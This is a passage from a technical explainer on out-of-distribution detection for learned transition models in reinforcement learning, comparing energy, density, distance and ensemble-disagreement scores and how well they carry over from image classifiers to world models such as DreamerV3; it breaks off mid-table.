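# Out-of-distribution detection for learned transition models

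## What makes a transition out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Much of the work on it concerns classifiers, which assign a label to a single input such as a photograph. A transition model instead predicts how a situation will change after an action, so that a robot or a game-playing program can compare actions before trying any of them. For a transition model, the task is to detect when a prediction, or a transition that has just happened, lies outside what the model learned.

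The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as a wheeled robot's position, heading and speed. An action, a, is something the agent can do next, such as a motor command. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The action leads to a next state, s′, and the true transition distribution p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible s′. The agent has no direct access to p, so training uses a log of triples (s, a, s′) that an earlier policy or a human operator produced, and adjusts the transition model until it gives high probability to the next states in the log.

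The model predicts one step at a time. To look further ahead, a program repeatedly feeds the predicted state back into the model with another action, producing a chain of predictions called a multi-step rollout. A planner is an algorithm that uses rollouts to search for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and the planner then starts again from the new observation.

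When the observations are camera images, the model often predicts a latent state, a compressed vector that an encoder network computes from the images. Zhu warns against confusing this vector with the real state of the environment. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every image, the model can predict it without error and the prediction is still useless, so a small error in latent space does not prove that the model has captured anything about the environment.

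### What a detector can score

A detector computes a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. With a transition model, it can compute the score from any one of three objects, and the choice determines how early it can raise the alarm.

The query (s, a) is available before the agent acts, so a detector can score it then. MOReL (2020), as described in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scores queries by training several transition models and labeling a state-action pair unknown if their predictions differ by more than a set amount. Any rollout that reaches an unknown pair ends in an artificial halt state with a large negative reward, which teaches the policy to avoid such pairs.

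A detector can also score the model's predicted next state before the agent acts. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, encode the last few steps of a rollout, including the newly predicted state, as one vector and measure its average distance to the nearest vectors from the log. If the distance is too large, they stop the rollout. This check can miss a wrong prediction that looks like an ordinary state, such as a prediction that the robot will stop short of a wall it will in fact hit.

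The triple (s, a, s′) can be observed only after the agent has acted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) compares the predicted next state with the observed one and marks the transition as out of distribution if the error exceeds a threshold. Only this score uses evidence of what the action did on that step, so only it can detect a familiar action on the step when it has a new effect. Because detection comes after the action, a robot may already have hit a wall.

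### Unfamiliar queries, changed dynamics, wrong predictions

An alarm may indicate an unfamiliar query, a change in the environment's dynamics, or a wrong prediction. These often occur together, but each can occur alone. For example, a robot's log might hold thousands of runs along one corridor, at speeds of up to half a metre per second.

The operator orders it to drive alongside the wall at 0.6 metres per second. This query is unfamiliar because the log contains no action that fast. But distance still grows in proportion to speed, so the model's prediction is right if it has learned that proportion.

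Next, a cleaner waxes the floor. The wheels, which never slipped before, now slip on one step in twenty. The robot's position and speed are still similar to those in the training data, and on the other nineteen steps it ends up where the model predicts. The transition distribution has changed, but detecting the change would take many steps.

A model can make a wrong prediction even when the query is familiar and the dynamics haven't changed. For example, the robot may drive straight at the wall on the old floor, at a speed that appears hundreds of times in the log. The wall stops the robot abruptly, but neural networks tend to fit smooth functions, so the model may predict that the robot ends up two centimetres inside the wall.

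Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint, draw similar lines. They discuss a formula that compares the probability of a whole trajectory τ on the training side with its probability in the environment, when both start from the same distribution of states:

q(τ) / p(τ) = ∏ₜ [q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] × [π_c(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)]

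Here q is the training dynamics, p the environment's dynamics, and π_c and π are the policies on the two sides. The policy ratio departs from 1 when the two policies favour different actions, which is how unfamiliar queries usually arise. The dynamics ratio departs from 1 if the model is wrong or the environment has changed, so a mismatch alone is not enough to identify the cause. Wibowo and colleagues caution against treating model error as proof of a changed environment.

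Some evidence suggests that models predict usefully on unfamiliar queries. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tests a method that uses a dynamics model to sort unfamiliar actions. The policy performed worse with versions of the model from 10,000 or 20,000 training steps than with the one from 100,000 steps. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that the finished model generalises beyond the dataset. This evidence is indirect because the comparison measures the policy's performance. Prediction error on the unfamiliar actions would be a more direct test.

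### Supported and reachable

A query or transition is supported if it is close to those in the training data. For actions, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the behavioural support of a state as the actions whose frequency in that state in the dataset is above a small threshold. A state or transition is reachable if it can occur under the true dynamics, even if it is not in the dataset.

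A room next door that the robot has never entered is reachable but unsupported. A position halfway through a brick wall is neither reachable nor supported. A position inside a partition is also unreachable, but it can look supported if the partition is thinner than the distance that a detector treats as close, because it then has logged neighbours on both sides. Collecting more data can bring the room into support, but it cannot make the inside of a wall reachable. A detector that rejects positions inside walls may therefore still miss the unexplored room, which the robot can enter.

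### Missing data and real randomness

Uncertainty about the next state has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that the recorded variables cannot explain, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor et al., 2020) illustrates this with cars on a highway. If nobody records the cars' speed, the distance they cover in a given time looks random however many cars are observed. If speed is recorded but every car drove at the same speed, the effect of a different speed is unknown, and observing cars at other speeds would reveal it.

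Haider and colleagues use five networks to estimate both randomness and the uncertainty from missing data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and the variance represents randomness. Each network learns from a different random resample of the same data, so that the spread between the networks' predictions represents the uncertainty from missing data.

Epistemic uncertainty is the part that matters for judging support. Sedlmeier and colleagues rely on an earlier result that it is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. However, a detector can only estimate this uncertainty, and the estimates vary in quality. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested predictions of future reward rather than of next states. Ensembles reliably separated new situations from old ones, but concrete dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly disabling parts of a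 single network, did not. Ensembles can also fail when several networks agree on the same mistake. This produces a silent error, which is a large error that the detector doesn't flag.

### The dispute over the definition

Haider and colleagues wrote in 2023 that reinforcement learning lacked a common understanding of "out of distribution". Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) still found no consensus in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. An image that fits none of a classifier's labels is clearly out of distribution, but decision problems have no such list of labels, and several quite different policies can be equally good.

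Prashant and colleagues define a transition as out of distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training, meaning that the dynamics have changed. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, and Haider and colleagues use similar definitions. Haider and colleagues require a severe perturbation of the decision process and exclude sensor noise alone.

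Under the rival definition, used by Sedlmeier and colleagues, a state-action pair is out of distribution if the agent did not encounter it in training. The room next door is therefore out of distribution even if the robot moves there as it did in training, whereas the definition based on changed probabilities would then count it as in distribution. The waxed corridor is in distribution under their definition but out of distribution under the other.

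In practice, Prashant and colleagues go beyond their headline definition by also counting "state-based" cases, where the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training or one whose outcome is close to random. They built their detector to catch both these cases and changed environments. Counting states with near-random outcomes as out of distribution is debatable. It may be wise to avoid such a state, but the agent may have visited it thousands of times.

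Which states are unfamiliar to an agent depends on how it learned. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* that an agent which learns from a fixed log trains on all of it repeatedly, including the poor trajectories. An agent that learns only from its current policy's experience may forget states it visited early on, so that only states close to its current trajectories count as familiar.

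Wibowo and colleagues use "distributional shift" only for a change in the process that generates the data. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, there is no shift, however much the scene changes, unless they switch to random or two-cell moves. By this definition, a gap in the log is not a shift. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, prefer an umbrella term that covers disturbances to both observations and dynamics. Their example is a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice obscures the camera and makes the road slippery.

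Because "out-of-distribution detection" can refer to different problems, two detectors may both do well at it on tests that have little in common. A detector that spots altered gravity may not spot an unexplored room.

### Grading a detector

The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another common metric is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of normal cases flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies.

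A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a high false-positive rate when it must catch 95% of anomalies. Suppose there are 20 anomalous transitions and 10 normal ones, and that 18 anomalies score above all ten normal transitions, one scores above six of them, and one scores above only two. The anomaly has the higher score in 180 + 6 + 2 = 188 of the 200 pairs, so AUROC is 0.94. To catch 95% of the anomalies, the alarm must go off for 19 of the 20, including the one that scores above only six normal transitions. The other four normal transitions then set it off too, so the false-positive rate is 40%, high enough that most operators would soon switch the alarm off.

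Papers also differ in how they report AUROC. A value below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal cases. Nasvytis and colleagues treat unusually low scores as suspicious too, so they report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. Haider and colleagues list a value of 0.27 for one detector under minor disturbances of a pole-balancing task, which would be 0.73 under Nasvytis and colleagues' convention.

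### Why errors matter more here than for a single label

In a rollout, each prediction is the starting point for the next, so an error carries forward in a way that a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not. An error of a few centimetres at the first step makes the second input slightly wrong, and by the tenth step the model may be predicting from a state unlike any in the log, even though the real robot has not moved.

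Kim and Sreenath tested an ensemble of learned transition models on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They started rollouts from held-out logged states and compared them with the actual trajectories. The average error rose from about 0.03 to 0.14 over ten steps, while disagreement within the ensemble changed only modestly. Disagreement identified high-error rollouts with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.91 for their own distance score, which takes recent history into account. These figures come from a preprint and a single simulated task. Error and distance also both grow as a rollout gets longer, which may explain part of the close relation between them.

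The other difference is that the agent uses these predictions to choose its actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Random error is enough to cause this. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the errors in their predicted values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the highest prediction will, on average, look about 2.5 points better than it is. So a model that is unbiased across all plans can still be badly wrong about the one the agent carries out.

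Model errors are often larger for unsupported actions. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) uses the term "model exploitation" for what can happen when rollouts drift out of the data's support. For example, if the model predicts that the robot in the corridor ends up inside the wall instead of stopping at it, a route through the wall will look like a shortcut.

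## How do energy and density scores work on a static classifier?

Researchers developed most detection scores for image classifiers. For an image x and a list of K labels, the network computes K numbers, f_1(x) to f_K(x), called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the largest of the classifier's softmax probabilities as a baseline score, now called maximum softmax probability. The detector flags an image if its score is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that this probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own, because misclassified and out-of-distribution images can also receive high values.

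Part of this overconfidence comes from the softmax. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the known labels, so a classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide all the probability between those two labels, even when the input is an aeroplane. Another part comes from the rectified linear units used in many networks, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. If an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, the logits of such a network eventually change at a constant rate. The gap between the top two logits can then grow without limit, so the top probability approaches 1 far from any training data.

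### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the classifier's logits but replaced the top probability with an energy:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x) / T)

An input with low energy counts as familiar. T is a temperature that rescales the logits. Raising T above 1 made detection worse, so the formulas below assume the recommended value, T = 1.

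The score comes from energy-based models, which assign a number E(x, y) to each pair of input and label and give low-energy pairs a high probability:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Σ_j exp(−E(x, j))

A softmax classifier with logits f_y(x) can be treated as an energy model with E(x, y) = −f_y(x). The softmax denominator, Σ_y exp(f_y(x)), normally only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Liu and colleagues use its negative logarithm, E(x), as a score for the input. The method works on any trained classifier without retraining, whereas energies defined on whole transitions need a separate model.

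The two scores are closely related:

log max_k p(k | x) = E(x) + max_k f_k(x)

On familiar images the energy tends to be low and the top logit high, so adding them cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues compare an image from the classifier's own dataset with a photograph of a house number. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the formula above, the top logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1. When one label dominates, the energy is close to the negative of the top logit.

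They also argue for energy scores on the grounds that they are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct label and equals E(x, y) + log Σ_j exp(−E(x, j)). The first term pushes down the energy of the correct label, and the second pushes up the energies of the others. Because the correct label usually dominates the sum in E(x), they conclude that training lowers E(x) on the training data overall. If the density of images is p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z is the same for every image, low energy means high density.

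### The 2020 experiments

Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used six other image collections as anomalies, including textures, house numbers and scenes. They set the threshold to accept 95% of normal test images and measured the share of anomalous images it also accepted. Papers on classifiers usually call this the false-positive rate at 95%, although it counts missed anomalies. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

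| Score | Trained on outliers? | Anomalies accepted, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Anomalies accepted, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | 51.04% | 0.909 | 80.41% |
| Energy | No | 33.01% | 0.919 | 73.60% |
| Softmax, Outlier Exposure | Yes | 8.53% | 0.983 | 58.10% |
| Energy, fine-tuned | Yes | 3.32% | 0.989 | 47.55% |

Without outlier training, the energy score reduced the share of anomalies missed on CIFAR-10 by 18 percentage points, but AUROC rose by only 0.01. AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 on house numbers. The improvement was much larger at the chosen threshold than in the overall ranking.

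The last two rows use a large collection of web images as examples of what is unfamiliar, after removing any that also appear in CIFAR. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method, trains the classifier to give every label the same probability on these images. Liu and colleagues instead add two squared hinge losses to the usual training loss, with a weight of 0.1:

mean of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

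Here x_in is a normal training image and x_out is an outlier. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. A normal image with an energy of −20 is 3 above its margin and adds a penalty of 9, while one at −25 adds nothing. An outlier at −8 is 3 below its margin and also adds 9. Classification error stayed at about 5%. These figures come from one fine-tuning run per model, so they do not show how much the results vary between runs.

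### Does energy follow density?

Adding a number c(x), which can differ between images, to all K logits multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(c(x)), so the factor cancels. The probabilities, predicted label and cross-entropy loss stay the same, but the energy changes from E(x) to E(x) − c(x).

With logits (2, 0, 0), the top probability is e² / (e² + 2) = 0.79 and the energy is −log(e² + 2) = −2.24. Adding 5 to each logit gives (7, 5, 5), which leaves the top probability at 0.79 but lowers the energy to −7.24. If the first logits come from a training photograph and the second from television static, the energy score ranks the static as more familiar, and the cross-entropy loss does not penalize this. In the extreme case, adding c(x) = E(x) to each logit makes the energy zero for every image. This happens if a program stores log-probabilities instead of raw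 logits. The classifier still works as before, but the energy score no longer carries any information.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) had already described this "extra degree of freedom" in the logits in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They used it to build JEM, a density model with the same formula for p(x). Ordinary classifier training uses only the classification loss, but they also trained p(x) explicitly, by repeatedly drawing samples from the model.

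The loss pushes energy in the direction that Liu and colleagues describe, at least for images that the network already classifies correctly. A gradient step taken directly on the logits raises the correct logit and lowers the others by the same total amount, which lowers the energy if the correct logit is already the largest. To follow the density, energy would also have to fall further for common images than for rare ones, and stay high where there are no data. The cross-entropy loss has no term for images outside the training set.

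The usual reply is that c(x) can't vary freely in real networks. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, so the average logit is the same kind of sum, with weights averaged over the labels. Because the loss gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, plain gradient descent leaves these averaged weights at their random initial values, and weight decay, a common form of regularisation, shrinks them towards zero. The average logit therefore tends to stay small, and the energy mostly reflects how strongly the features favour one label. This gives good reason to expect energy to be useful, but it also means the score depends on the network and its training as well as on the data.

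*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026), a preprint, provides some evidence of this dependence. It compares scores on classifiers that learn the classes of a bird dataset in successive batches. With five batches, energy had an AUROC of 0.838 and softmax had 0.793. With twenty, energy had 0.734 and softmax had 0.796. Energy lost its advantage when the training procedure changed, though the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

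Fine-tuning on outliers partly solves the problem, because its two hinge losses depend on absolute energies and so change when the logits shift. Liu and colleagues also tried a single loss on the difference between normal and outlier energies. The difference could stabilise, but the energies themselves did not. This is expected, since adding one constant to every logit leaves the difference unchanged. Even with the two hinge losses, training constrains energies only on the images it uses, and energies elsewhere depend on how the network generalises.

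A comparison with JEM also casts doubt on whether density explains energy's success. JEM's trained density detected anomalies less well than the energy of Liu and colleagues' ordinary classifier, although the networks were not identical. With house numbers as anomalies, JEM's density reached an AUROC of 0.67 and the classifier's energy reached 0.91. With CIFAR-100 images as anomalies, they reached 0.67 and 0.87.

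### Likelihood and distance

A more direct approach is to train a generative model on the normal images and flag any image to which it gives a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can fail badly, as models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs. Grathwohl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.05 for one such model, Glow, on these two datasets, so its ranking was almost completely reversed.

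Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the models capture low-level statistics of the images rather than their content. Their analysis of one version of Glow also implies that the failure would persist for any parameter values, so training that version for longer would not fix it.

Even a perfect density model may not be the best detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives an example in which normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same density under the normal data, although 2 is far more likely to be an anomaly. Ranking points by that density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, whereas treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.92. The second ranking is the same as ranking by the ratio p(x | anomaly) / p(x), but calculating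 that ratio requires some idea of what the anomalies look like.

Distance scores compare features instead of pixels. The features φ(x) are usually the values in the network's second-to-last layer. The Mahalanobis score uses the mean μ_c of these features for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features spread in each direction:

d(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

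If the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a step of 2 away from the mean adds 1 to d in the first direction and 16 in the second. This measure is also a kind of density score, because it treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud. A nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume a shape. It measures how far a new image's features are from the closest stored features of the training images, as Kim and Sreenath do with pieces of rollouts.

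The best score depends on the type of anomaly. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 15% of texture images, compared with 53% for the energy score. For scene images, the rates were 69% for Mahalanobis and 40% for energy.

### Classifier detection in 2025 and 2026

The later study *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one architecture but differed in how they were trained. No detector was best throughout. SCALE, which reshapes the network's internal activations and usually feeds them into an energy score, had the best average rank, while maximum softmax probability was among the weaker methods. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Training methods that raised classification accuracy above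 the standard level tended to make detection slightly worse, especially for scores that rely on the network's output. Krumpl and colleagues recommend distance scores or feature statistics for networks with heavily customised training.

The large gains from outlier data also need qualification, because results vary with the anomalies tested. *AOE* (2026) lists an AUROC of 0.999 for Outlier Exposure on a CIFAR-100 classifier when the anomalies come from Tiny ImageNet, but only 0.767 when they come from CIFAR-10.

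In a related practice, researchers leave the classifier unchanged but fit the detector on anomalous images. They usually test it on held-out images from the same anomalous dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in the preprint *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, held out the whole dataset instead. For a linear detector on ImageNet features, average AUROC fell from 0.989 under the usual test to 0.917. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a Mahalanobis-type score that used no anomalies. The detector had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not hurt performance in this way.

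Anomalies that resemble the training data remain hard to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on a single type of image and calls detecting new classes of that type "largely unsolved". One reference detector missed about 1% of images from other domains but 81% of images from new classes in the same domain. A score with a high AUROC also gives little information about the kind of anomaly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that energy and Mahalanobis scores separated normal from anomalous images well, but the scores for different kinds of anomaly overlapped heavily.

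### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve the underlying problem. Logit-based scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and classifier training doesn't reward learning features that would show this.

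Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Nothing in the training required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. Logit scores can both flag normal images and miss anomalous ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which makes the correct label uncertain even though the image is normal. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with anomalous ones, AUROC was around 0.6. Networks were also as confident about images of striped textures, which match no ImageNet class, as about normal images.

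To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, they trained a linear classifier, called an oracle, on examples of both normal and anomalous features. They count the oracle's error as irreducible. On a difficult set of anomalies, this error was still above 5% for a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. The oracle measures only what a linear rule can do, so a more flexible rule might do somewhat better. They also found that keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the directions that helped with one set of anomalies made detection worse on others.

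Their objection extends to epistemic uncertainty, which they argue would vanish with unlimited normal data even though anomalies would still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew. But that experiment trained only a single linear layer on fixed features, and a large dataset can completely determine the parameters of such a layer. Deep networks can make the same predictions throughout the training data and still make different ones outside it, so the result may not carry over to ensembles of them.

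In the preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, responds to Li and colleagues and calls his findings complementary to theirs. He traced one apparent failure to a faulty benchmark. The "anomalous" class, office memos, was in the training data, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar and scored an AUROC of 0.326. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector scored 0.911. Even on his corrected tests, a classifier trained with labelled anomalies separated them far better than any detector trained only on normal data.

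Lee and Kang's results are relevant to the same gap, although they did not write them as a reply. The oracle is tested on the same anomalous datasets it was trained on, so much of its advantage may come from recognising those datasets. This makes the oracle a poor target for a detector that will meet unknown anomalies, and also supports Li and colleagues' observation that useful features differ between kinds of anomaly.

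Krumpl and colleagues provide a partial counterexample to the complaint that scores from an ordinary classifier only measure doubt about the label. Maximum softmax probability separated anomalies from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified images with only 0.68. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.90 in both comparisons. It did no better than chance at telling correct classifications from errors, so it was not simply measuring doubt about the label.

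## What breaks when a classifier's score is moved to a transition model?

A transition model can be treated as a classifier whose input is the query (s, a) and whose label is the next state s′, but the energy score from image classification usually cannot be computed for it when the state is continuous. The score is attractive because it can be applied to a network that is already trained, but it is computed from logits, one for each label in a fixed list. A network that predicts continuous values, such as a robot's position and speed, usually has no logits.

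### A Gaussian model scoring its own prediction

Many transition models output a Gaussian distribution instead. For each of the D coordinates of the next state, the network computes a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i, both of which depend on the query. The log-density of a next state s′ is

log p(s′ | s, a) = −Σ_i (s′_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²) − Σ_i log σ_i − (D/2) log 2π

The nearest equivalent of maximum softmax probability is the density that the model gives its own best guess. The best guess is the mean, and setting s′ = μ makes the first sum zero:

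log p(μ | s, a) = −Σ_i log σ_i − (D/2) log 2π

The score now depends only on the predicted spread, not on the predicted mean. Scoring a random draw from the prediction gives the same ranking on average, because each squared error then averages σ_i², so the first sum averages D/2 at every query.

For a query that appears many times in the log, the likelihood is highest when σ_i² equals the average squared distance between the logged next states and μ_i. The predicted variance therefore estimates how random the outcome is. Suppose the robot has crossed a wet patch of floor a thousand times, and its position afterwards varied by about 10 centimetres. It has never driven onto carpet, where the network happens to predict a spread of 1 centimetre. With positions in metres, the log-density is 1.4 for the wet patch and 3.7 for the carpet, so the score ranks the carpet as more familiar. The network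 could equally have predicted a large spread on carpet, because the loss has no term for queries outside the log.

Training a model on squared error is equivalent to fixing its variance. A model with fixed variance gives every query the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 for any set of anomalies.

The first sum can be computed again once the next state is observed, but by then the agent has already acted. To score a query beforehand, researchers often compare the predictions of several networks. To exclude randomness from the comparison, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a divergence that compares the entropy of the pooled prediction with the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks predict the same 10-centimetre spread around the same point, the divergence is zero. If they predict 1-centimetre spreads around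 points a metre apart, it is large. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that models trained on the same transitions often disagree more where training support is weak, but calls disagreement a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete anomaly score.

### World models with logits for each code

World models with discrete latent states do have logits. DreamerV3, a widely used one, represents part of its latent state as 32 categorical variables, or codes, with 32 classes each. Its transition network outputs 32 logits for each code, and a separate softmax turns each set into probabilities. If ℓ_gk is the logit of class k in code g, the natural energy is a sum over the codes:

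E(s, a) = −Σ_g log Σ_k exp(ℓ_gk(s, a))

The product of the softmax denominators has one term for every combination of classes. Adding the softmaxes' energies therefore gives exactly the energy of a classifier that treats each complete set of codes as one label. For DreamerV3, that classifier would have about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ labels.

This energy is low when some logits are large, and training tends to make them large where the next code is predictable. For example, a lookup table might store two logits for each query, one for each class of a two-class code, all starting at zero. If a query is always followed by the same class, each training step raises that class's logit and lowers the other, so the energy keeps falling. If each class follows half the time, the steps cancel on average, and the energy stays near its starting value of −0.69 even after a million visits. A rarely visited but predictable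 query can therefore have lower energy than a frequently visited query whose next code is random. A real network shares parameters between queries, so the effect is less clear-cut, but the energy still depends on both predictability and familiarity, much as the Gaussian score does.

The logit shift that affects classifiers is also worse here, because each code can have its own shift at each query. A related problem in image classifiers is that some classes have larger logits on normal data, whatever the image. *TriScore* (2026), a preprint, corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy. The same correction would be easy to apply to each code, but it would remove only the offsets that stay the same across queries. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into each code's probabilities. The score has to use the network's raw output, because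 logits recomputed from the mixed probabilities always have zero energy.

A published test of this exact score is hard to find. The closest is in the preprint *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, by Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026). They apply log(1 + exp(ℓ)) to each logit ℓ and sum the results within a code to get S, which they interpret as an amount of evidence. The "doubt" about a code is W / (W + S), where W is 1 or 2 depending on the model. They computed this doubt on four unmodified world models and on versions they had trained to make S meaningful.

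In one test, Wen and colleagues trained an agent in a first-person maze with one room sealed. They then opened the room and compared scores for frames from that room with scores for familiar frames. These scores take the newly arrived image into account. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five training runs.

| World model | Doubt, unmodified model | Entropy of the prediction | Disagreement of five transition networks | Doubt, after their training |
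|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| EMERALD | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| OC-STORM | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

On the unmodified DreamerV3, the ranking was largely reversed. Flipping the score would raise the AUROC to 0.76 for DreamerV3 but lower it to 0.25 for OC-STORM. An engineer would need examples of anomalies to know which direction was right.

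Another test scored imagined rollouts before any new observation. Wen and colleagues replaced the true actions with random ones and divided the model's uncertainty under the random actions by its uncertainty under the true ones. Across 16 combinations of world model and task, this ratio ranged from 0.70 to 1.19 for the unmodified models and was below 1 in five cases. After training with their method, random actions raised uncertainty in every case, more than fivefold in one. The ratio is a rough measure because it ignores how much the two sets of scores overlap. Random actions may also resemble the training data if the agent explored at random early in training.

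These results do not show how well the log-sum-exp energy would perform, because it and Wen and colleagues' total can rank predictions in opposite orders. If one logit in a code is 12 and the other 31 are zero, log-sum-exp gives 12 and the total gives 33. If all 32 logits are 3, the values are 6.5 and 98. Both formulas still depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax probabilities do not determine.

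Wen and colleagues prove a similar point about their own design. In their example, eight observations fall 6, 2 and 0 times into three classes, which gives predicted probabilities of about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Evidence totals of 18 or 198 can give exactly the same probabilities. The prediction loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both totals. They therefore add a penalty that pushes all evidence towards zero, and only the transitions in the training data counteract it. The penalty probably explains much of the improvement in the last column, but they also changed how the model combines predictions with new images, so the table does not isolate the penalty's effect.

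Working with probabilities avoids the shift. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses cross-entropy to compare latent-state predictions made with and without the model's memory of earlier steps. But the comparison also uses the current image, so it can't flag an action before the agent takes it.

### Unfamiliar states, unfamiliar actions and surprising outcomes

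The log-density of a whole transition splits into three terms:

log p(s, a, s′) = log p(s) + log p(a | s) + log p(s′ | s, a)

A low log p(s) indicates an unfamiliar state, such as a room the robot has never entered. A low log p(a | s) indicates an action that is unusual in that state, such as driving along the corridor at 0.6 metres per second. A low log p(s′ | s, a) indicates a surprising outcome, such as a slip on the waxed floor.

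A transition model learns only the outcome term. Its training loss is the negative sum of log p(s′ | s, a) over the logged transitions, so it takes the state and action as inputs and never has to predict them. Adding the state and action terms to the loss would not help, because they do not depend on the transition network's parameters and so add nothing to its gradient. If a state-action pair appears twice as often in the data, its errors get twice the weight, but the ideal prediction stays the same.

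Suppose the log contains 10,000 steps, and the robot was at one junction in 1,000 of them. It drove straight 990 times and turned left 10 times. Every left turn ended in the same place, but about 5% of the straight drives ended in a slip.

| Transition | log p(s) | log p(a \| s) | log p(s′ \| s, a) | Total |
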